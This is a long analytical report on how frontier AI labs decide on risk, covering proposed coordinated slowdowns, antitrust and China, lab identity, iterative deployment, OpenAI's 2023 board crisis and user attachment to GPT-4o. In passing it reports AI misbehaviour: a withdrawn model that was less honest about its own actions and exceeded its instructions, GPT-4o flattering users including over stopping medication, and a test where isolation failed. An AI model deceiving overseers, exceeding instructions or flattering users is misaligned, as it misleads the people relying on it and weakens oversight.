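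A joint deal needs proof of compliance, which independent inspectors would supply. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large has good reason not to upset its client. The Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft had a similar conflict of interest.

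The more costly steps still depend on others. By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will not slow down alone, and its business plan depends on automating AI research, the trend Amodei gave as a reason for slowing. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed that everyone slow down. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

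In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed defining a shared limit in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

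Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. He expected major new capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity fell to between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's proposal for shared checks in December also left the first threshold open.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict. Two models might predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 70. If one splits the passage into 70 tokens and the other into 100, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.7, and only the second seems close to the limit. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference. A harder problem is that a lab could make a model more dangerous without improving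 its predictions, for instance by giving it better tools or more time to work. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", which would have to account for such changes.

### Antitrust and China

US competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement between labs to delay releases. Courts treat some deals between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge other deals under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. A promise by rivals to delay their products looks a lot like restricting output. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that the labs feared this too.

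Less ambitious cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing, would be easier to defend. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution can deter even useful work of this kind. An article in Lawfare recommends legal safe harbours, and guidance from the two federal antitrust agencies saying they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Neither remedy would automatically cover an agreement to hold back products.

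*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) takes the opposite view of the law and calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative likewise objects that rules only rich companies can afford would protect Anthropic from newcomers. These objections have some merit. A joint slowdown would save the leading labs a lot of money on computing, so they might want one even if the danger were small. Their agreement would therefore be poor evidence of danger, and a limit they set in private would deserve suspicion.

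A government limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because US law lets competitors lobby together for regulation. It would also bind labs that refused to join voluntarily, which is why Amodei called regulation of all the American frontier labs the most effective method. But it requires a willing government, and President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared the US would fall behind China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

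Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust the plan, which includes strict limits on chip exports. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect American dominance. A government that sees an offer of restraint this way is unlikely to slow its own companies in return.

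How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. If US labs are eight months ahead, a joint slowdown that delays them by four months would leave them in front, unless Chinese developers caught up faster by copying their methods. If they are only two months ahead, the same slowdown would put them behind. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American position, while The New York Times describes Chinese models as already competitive.

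## How does a lab's picture of itself affect the risks it takes?

Labs with the same rivals and similar finances can make different release decisions. Part of the explanation may be organisational identity, a concept Stuart Albert and David Whetten introduced in 1985. It refers to what members believe is central, distinctive and lasting about their organisation. Identity is narrower than culture. It is the answer staff would give if asked what kind of organisation they work for.

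Nobody has measured identity inside a frontier AI lab and compared it with the lab's decisions. The case for a link rests on research in other organisations, experiments on individuals, and what the labs and their staff have said in public.

### A transport agency and its homeless visitors

In *Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich studied the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, bridges, tunnels and a large bus terminal. In the 1980s growing numbers of homeless people were living in its buildings. Dutton and Dukerich interviewed 25 employees and read internal documents and press coverage to find out how the agency's response changed.

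Staff saw the Port Authority as a body of technical experts that should not be doing social work, so at first they treated homelessness as a police matter. But they were also proud of the agency's high standards and were upset when the press called it heartless. By the end of the decade the agency was helping to pay for drop-in centres, but quietly, because staff still did not want it to be seen as a social service.

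The study covers one organisation, and identity was not the only cause of the change, because the number of homeless people was also rising. Still, it suggests looking at which problems a lab's staff regard as somebody else's job and what kind of criticism hurts them.

### Who joins and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations become more uniform because people join places that suit them and leave places that don't. A lab could become bolder in this way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a team has 100 cautious and 100 bold people, and each year 30% of the cautious people and 10% of the bold ones leave. If nobody replaces them, about 34 cautious and 73 bold people remain after three years, and the cautious share has fallen from 50% to 32%.

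Sam Altman has explained why safety researchers left OpenAI in similar terms. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This is good evidence of how Altman sees his company, but weaker evidence of why others left. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on long-term risks, said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

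Recruitment can also make a lab more careful. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI risk, argues that labs are afraid their staff will conclude they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire good people. A lab that recruits on its reputation for safety has more to lose than one that never claimed to be safe.

### What counts as failure

Staff who think of their lab as a pioneer may see a late launch as a failure, while staff who think of it as a guardian may see a serious incident that way. In prospect theory's terms, the lab's identity helps set the reference point against which staff judge gains and losses.

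Leaders can shift that reference point through how they describe decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed its instructions. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If staff come to see an abandoned launch as ordinary quality control, abandoning the next one will hurt their pride less. However, Altman may only have wanted to reassure customers.

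### Whether a good self-image excuses risk

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who had first rejected openly sexist statements were more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. Staff at a lab who see themselves as the responsible ones might likewise take risks that they would condemn in a rival.

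The evidence for this licensing effect is weak. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the licensed group would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways, they got 0.18 and −0.05. An effect of 0.18 would lower the 59% to 55%, and −0.05 would mean no licensing. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to reproduce a well-known experiment in which people gave less to charity after writing about themselves in flattering words, and had found no effect.

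Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) looked for the same pattern in companies. Among 49 large American firms, those with a better record of social responsibility tended to behave worse afterwards, especially if the chief executive liked to appear moral. The study is closer to an AI lab's situation than a laboratory experiment is, but its sample is small and other differences between the firms could explain the result.

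A good self-image can also lead people to behave well. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz (2012) found that people who recalled specific, recent good deeds then became less generous, while people who thought about their good behaviour in more abstract terms acted consistently with it. An organisation's identity is abstract, so these findings suggest that people might live up to it more often than they use it as an excuse.

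Unlike moral licensing, "better us than someone careless" is an argument, and it might be correct. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 2% chance. If the careful lab replaces the careless one, the risk halves. If both operate, the combined risk rises to 2.98%. In that case, the careful lab makes the world safer only if its example, research or lobbying cuts the careless lab's risk to about 1%. People who work at a lab that prides itself on being careful have an obvious reason to believe it has this much influence.

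### Professed identities and actual decisions

The table compares five labs' descriptions of themselves with one decision each lab made. These decisions are well documented, but each lab has also made more cautious ones.

| Lab | How it has described itself | A decision it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity | Launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after about a week of tests for catastrophic risk |
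| Anthropic | An AI safety and research company | Dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Building AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025, weeks before publishing its safety documentation |
| Meta | In 2024, a champion of open models | Released the weights of its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024 |
| xAI | Seeking truth and trying to understand the universe | Launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, a day after Grok posted antisemitic messages |

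Most of these self-descriptions are too broad to predict what a lab will decide. OpenAI could say it was serving humanity whether it launched a model or withheld it. Meta's description was more specific. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and Meta then released weights that it could not recall. A year later he wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it made open.

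Google described the first Gemini 2.5 Pro release as experimental. A label like that lets a lab postpone its safety paperwork without feeling that it has broken its own standards.

xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts partly to instructions to speak bluntly and not fear offending politically correct people. Those instructions were close to the rebellious personality xAI had advertised since Grok first appeared, so the company's own explanation links its self-image to the failure. It would be a guess to say that the same attitude explains the missing safety report.

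### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

Part of OpenAI's identity is iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in stages and improving safeguards based on what use reveals. In *Our approach to AI safety*, an early statement of the method, OpenAI said that society needed time to adjust to more capable AI. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, it said that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. It thought that experience with each system was the way to make the next one safe, so that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Anyone who believes this will regard a release as part of safety work, and may think a colleague who wants to delay it is holding up learning.

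The argument holds under some conditions. Suppose a model has a hidden fault that will cause harm h if the lab releases it. The lab then learns about the fault, and with probability t the lesson prevents a larger harm H from the next model. Release reduces total harm when

h < t × H

To take invented figures, if h is $1 million and H is $1 billion, the lesson needs only a 0.1% chance of carrying over, but if h is $10 billion and H is $100 billion, it needs a 10% chance. The formula also assumes that the lab could not have found the fault by testing, and that somebody can still apply the lesson after the harm.

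Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted that lessons would carry over reliably. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and says it may limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings.

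The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that a decent chance of human extinction is a reason to wait until developers know how to avoid it, whereas OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn. The dispute is about whether the first serious failure could cause extinction, in which case nothing learned from it would justify the risk.

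OpenAI's 2025 post also cited the release of GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of "outsized caution" from the days when the company expected a sudden jump. In 2019 OpenAI had withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over several months. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on the release, disputed the post's account. He wrote that the staged release had nothing to do with sudden jumps and was fully consistent with iterative deployment.

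Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. He thought the post implied that staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify caution, and that without it the company should "just keep shipping". If people at OpenAI remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may cite it against anyone who proposes a delay. No public evidence shows that this has affected a particular decision.

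### Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but that the stakes of each failure were rising as the models became more capable.

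Much of Robinson's essay is about OpenAI's picture of itself. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he argued that humility does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence, and that their approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* also reports that he described working in "perpetual sprints" and claimed that this approach "guarantees periodic failures".

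In the NPR interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world required far more rigour and redundancy. In terms of the formula, he thinks h has grown a great deal.

Robinson proposed that labs hire people with safety experience from other industries and wait for new science before building much more capable systems. According to passages quoted by thezvi, he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such people could probably help most with isolating models and planning for human error. They would be less help in making a model choose well when nobody is watching, which Robinson considers an unsolved scientific problem.

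His testimony carries some weight because he was criticising a system he had helped design. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, so he was not accusing them of bad faith. But he led the writing of safety reports and was not an engineer, and people who resign in protest may judge a company more harshly than those who stay. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* raises the opposite possibility, that after three years at OpenAI he had absorbed many of its assumptions.

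An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. The company had just withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company can do all this and still be overconfident, so the reply did not settle Robinson's main point. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, conceded more in comments reproduced by thezvi. He agreed that safety engineering from other fields was not well enough established, and said that practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

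Brundage replied to the essay that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it had perhaps made sense briefly in the GPT-3 era, but that companies now used it to release products with flaws they already knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and argued that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company would have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage then narrowed his complaint, saying that he had no regrets if the term only meant getting some real-world experience, but that he should have foreseen it would give people "license to sloppiness".

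Roon's defence makes the doctrine almost impossible to fault, because it counts a smooth release as a success and a bad one as a lesson. A fairer standard is whether use revealed something that testing could not have shown, without doing too much harm. OpenAI's internal use of the long-task model seems to meet this standard, because the company built new tests from failures that its earlier tests had missed. Releasing a product with a known flaw usually does not meet it, because the company incurs h and learns little.

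The Hugging Face breach fits neither side of this argument neatly. It happened during a test rather than after a release, so it was not strictly a failure of iterative deployment. It better supports Robinson's complaint about confidence, since the people who ran the test trusted an isolation system that failed.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi argues that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but compares repeatedly patching symptoms to sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development, no live internet access during frontier training, and new safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has therefore kept the stages but now asks for more evidence before each one. The document cannot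 show whether staff have also become less confident.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so its staff have strong reason to see the company as the careful one. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in the version that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

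Anthropic gave up a firm rule about its own conduct and, in return, offered outsiders more disclosure through its Risk Reports. Its main argument for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

The change removed most of the pledge's practical value. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the lab at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close behind, which is exactly when the exemption applies. On the other hand, outsiders might have relied on a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and it was more honest to withdraw it before Anthropic had to act on it.

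A month earlier, Dario Amodei had published an essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi read it as affirming a commitment to race, based on the "better us" argument that others would go ahead regardless. Anthropic's documents show that it withdrew the pledge and what reasons it gave, but not whether its leaders were persuaded by those reasons or merely found them convenient.

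Some testimony suggests that a safety-first identity can make a lab complacent. thezvi says Anthropic has put considerable effort into its safety culture and finds its technical staff unusually aware of their responsibility. But he also says that people he spoke to there expected to muddle through because they were better at operations than their rivals. These are one outsider's impressions. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not explain what he meant, and nothing he wrote links his departure to the revised policy.

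Later in 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill on AI. As Wiblin describes it, only the Commerce Secretary could have requested an order to halt a model's training, and only from a single court and with proof of imminent risk. Each order would have lapsed after 45 days. People who consider their company the careful one may see less need for outsiders to be able to stop it. But Anthropic had clashed repeatedly with the Trump administration and had good reason not to give it wide discretion. Wiblin accepts this but says Anthropic could have left the power with the states. After heavy criticism, the company said it would rewrite the parts of the bill that overrode state law.

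Earlier that year, Anthropic's identity does seem to have restrained it. The company risked losing government business by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its image as a protector then helped it commercially. Gizmodo's *There was just an unusually unsettling Pentagon-related resignation at OpenAI* describes it as "raking in record revenue". Anthropic could not have been sure of this when it refused. But now that it knows acting on principle can be good for business, a similar refusal in future would be weaker evidence of its values.

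That dispute was about how customers use a model, not whether the model was safe enough to build. A long and costly pause while Anthropic was clearly ahead would be better evidence of restraint in development.

### Launch dates, names and pledges

A lab shows how it sees itself in its launch dates, model names, claimed breakthroughs and published promises. Any of these can become a commitment, because the lab would be embarrassed to go back on it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing company division if they had chosen that division themselves. NASA's Teacher in Space programme may have similarly affected how its managers talked about risk.

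OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet a launch date set by company leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the testing team said they had finished the tests, but that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful.

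The Wall Street Journal later reported that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. In its August safety report, OpenAI rated the overall risk as medium, which its framework allowed. These accounts make it fairly clear that OpenAI set the launch date before it had the test results. They do not show that leaders would have kept to that date if the tests had gone badly, or that they chose it to upstage Google.

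A model's name can create a similar expectation on a smaller scale. A lab can quietly discard an unnamed version, but once customers expect a numbered successor, the lab has to explain why none has arrived. OpenAI accepted that obligation with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Claiming a breakthrough doesn't always stop a lab from pausing the model behind it either. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. About two months later it disclosed that this was the long-task model it had taken offline, as thezvi recounts. The pause was probably easier because OpenAI had not yet promised the model to customers.

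Published safety promises have often proved less binding than launch dates. OpenAI promised its team on long-term risk 20% of its computing power, but Nolan reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune the company never provided it. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI signed in November give four organisations, including METR, access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the evaluations but judged that they did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling a different promise, made at the White House.

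These are only a few cases, but visibility may explain the difference. Everyone can see when a lab misses a promised launch date, but outsiders could not see how much computing power a safety team received. A lab would probably be more likely to keep a safety promise to avoid embarrassment if the promise included a number and a deadline, and someone outside the company could check it.

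## How does attachment to staff and products affect decisions about risk?

A lab can become attached to what it already has, such as a chief executive, a research team or a model that customers like. Attachment here means that the lab would accept more risk to keep them than their future value justifies. This is hard to show from outside, because any sensible company would try to keep good staff and popular products.

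### Choosing the same division twice

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play the finance chief of a struggling company. Some chose whether the consumer or industrial products division would get an extra $10 million, while the others read that a different finance officer had made that choice. Everyone then saw five years of invented results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further while the other did the opposite. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

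The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first payment. The right-hand column comes from *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment online with 400 Americans.

| Who made the first choice | Results since then | Original, 1976 | Repeat, 2025 |
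|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | $13.1m | $8.4m |
| The participant | Good | $9.2m | $11.5m |
| Someone else | Bad | $9.4m | $7.0m |
| Someone else | Good | $8.4m | $9.0m |

In the original experiment, students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $3.6 million more than students who had inherited it. They also gave it more than other students gave a division that was doing well. Staw explained this as self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a bad result spend more in the hope of proving they were right.

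Dhanda and colleagues replicated only part of this result. Their participants still favoured a division they had chosen, by about $1.9 million on average. But they took money away from divisions that did badly, and personal responsibility made no more difference after bad results than after good ones. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. Their study left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing. That may explain the difference, because people who reverse a choice they have defended in writing must also go back on their defence.

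The wider literature supports the idea more strongly. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent more time and money. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments on past spending and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. Pooled results may be too high because journals are more likely to publish positive findings. Most of the participants were also spending imaginary money.

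The evidence suggests that a lab executive who commissioned a model will judge it a little more generously than a newcomer would. There is much less reason to think that bad test results would make the executive more committed to it.

One remedy is to have someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme separates the two roles, but OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for both the company's plans and the final decision on a release.

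### When it makes sense to carry on

Persisting with a troubled project is often the right choice. Suppose finishing it will cost c more, and it will then be worth V with probability p. Leaving aside any harm to others, the company should continue when

p × V > c

Whether a company should finish a project depends on the project's expected value and remaining cost, not on the money already spent. If a company has spent $90 million on a project that needs another $20 million and has a 50% chance of being worth $60 million, it should finish the project, because the expected value of $30 million is more than the remaining cost. It will still lose money overall, and critics may well call the decision escalation of commitment. If the chance is only 25%, the expected value is $15 million and the company should stop.

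A newly trained model is an extreme case, since the lab has already paid for most of it and can start selling it at little further cost. Even executives who ignored past spending would want to release it, so eagerness to release is poor evidence of escalation. A better check is whether they would release the same model, with the same test results, if another company had given it to them for free. Labs can also abandon a finished product, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

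People may also persist because they can't tell whether a project is failing. In an experiment by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some received clear feedback at first and others ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback then increased their spending.

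This explanation fits AI labs well, because test results on a new model's dangers are usually ambiguous. It also calls for a different remedy, since replacing a proud executive would do little if the successor faced the same unclear results. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists publicly stated limits among the pressures that lead people to abandon a project. A capability threshold in a safety framework could serve as such a limit, but only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it.

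### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no other explanation. The company was controlled by a non-profit, and as the non-profit's directors they had a duty to its mission, not to the company's investors. Four of the six made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

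By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and staff who wanted to follow them expected to be hired too. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. Sutskever also signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

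Staff had financial as well as personal reasons to sign the letter, which is often taken as proof of loyalty to Altman. Many publicly expressed affection for him and for one another that weekend. But Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was also about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so even employees who were indifferent to him had a good reason to want him back.

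Signing also became the safer choice once most employees had signed, because the rest risked being left with nearly worthless shares in an empty company. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. The board also hadn't explained what Altman had done, and staff could reasonably object to that whatever they thought of him. People could have signed for any of these reasons, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how much of the revolt came from attachment.

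### What the reversal taught boards

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the company's summary in March 2024, the firm traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Toner later gave a different emphasis, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

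On either account, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but depended on people who could leave. They seem to have badly misjudged how staff would react. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had not expected staff to cheer the decision or to feel strongly about it.

A board could learn from this to find out how many people would leave, and where they could go, before it overrules a chief executive, and to prepare an explanation it can publish. OpenAI's employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without hearing the board's reasons. But directors might instead conclude that they should never overrule a popular chief executive, which would make the formal check on release decisions largely ineffective. In The Economist in 2024, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They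 were defending their record after losing the fight, but events give their argument some support.

Delaying one model would probably provoke a much weaker reaction. Employees might be annoyed by two more months of testing, but they would keep their leader and most of the value of their shares. The November crisis is therefore better evidence of how staff react to losing a chief executive than of how they would react to a delay.

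### Scarce researchers

The employees' threat worked because OpenAI could not have replaced them quickly. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals compete hard for them. In 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A lab that fears losing these people may release products sooner than it should, because researchers want to see their work in use and can take it elsewhere.

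Fear of losing staff can make a lab either less careful or more careful. In the earlier example, a lab that counts everyone's losses accepts a $100 million delay to prevent an expected $200 million in harm. Suppose three researchers, each worth $50 million to the lab, would leave for a rival if it waited. The delay would then cost $250 million, and the lab would release the model. If the same three would instead leave over a rushed release, waiting would save the lab $150 million, which is more than the delay costs. The lab would then benefit from waiting even if the extra tests did not reduce the risk at all.

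In 2018, Google gave way to pressure from employees for restraint. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. The concession was fairly cheap because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though Google may have given up larger orders later.

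Whether a lab's dependence on its staff makes it more or less cautious is decided by what the people who are hardest to replace want. If cautious staff have already left, as Schneider's theory suggests they might, dependence on the remaining researchers will push the lab to move faster.

### The flattering update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after a rushed week of safety tests, and it became ChatGPT's default model. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and, in one case, a decision to stop taking medication.

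OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts. During training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good. People in a small live trial had liked the update and, according to The New York Times, were more likely to come back each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the good results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

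Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a worry that they couldn't express as a number. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good.

OpenAI seems to have trusted its usage data too much, which is hard to call attachment to a product. The update was new, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. A wish for growth and honest confidence in the method would explain this trust equally well, because the measure of users' approval also measured commercial success.

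### Users who wanted the old model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some wrote that they had lost a friend or a source of comfort, and others complained that the change had disrupted their work. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so soon afterwards. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that removing a model so suddenly had been a mistake.

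Attachment among users is therefore well documented, in their own words and in Altman's. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million of some 800 million weekly users. But not everyone who complained in August was attached to GPT-4o. GPT-5 looked worse than it was because the system that chose which version of it would answer a question had broken down on launch day.

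OpenAI's own behaviour suggests little attachment to GPT-4o. The company removed the model as soon as it had a successor, then brought it back for paying users. It could have done so because it feared cancelled subscriptions or as ordinary customer service, and Altman's statement that people had come to depend on the model supports the second explanation. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders kept GPT-4o because they were fond of it.

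OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, although Altman had promised plenty. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because people on the free service could not choose it, and even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

By then several families had sued OpenAI, claiming that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. The company has denied responsibility for the death in the best-known case. The lawsuits gave it another reason to retire the model, but the reasons it cited were low usage and improvements in newer models.

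These events weaken one argument for iterative deployment, which assumes that a lab can withdraw a model if use reveals a problem. OpenAI could easily reverse the April update because users had only had it for a few days and many disliked it. By August, people had built habits and relationships around GPT-4o, and OpenAI's attempt to remove it lasted about a day. A lab will tend to discover slow-acting harms, such as emotional dependence, when the model has become hardest to withdraw. The users most at risk may also object most strongly. A lab could prepare by telling users before launch how long a model will be available and what would lead the lab to withdraw it early.

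### Anthropic's promises about old models

Anthropic's users get attached to models too. In August 2025 about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company had retired.

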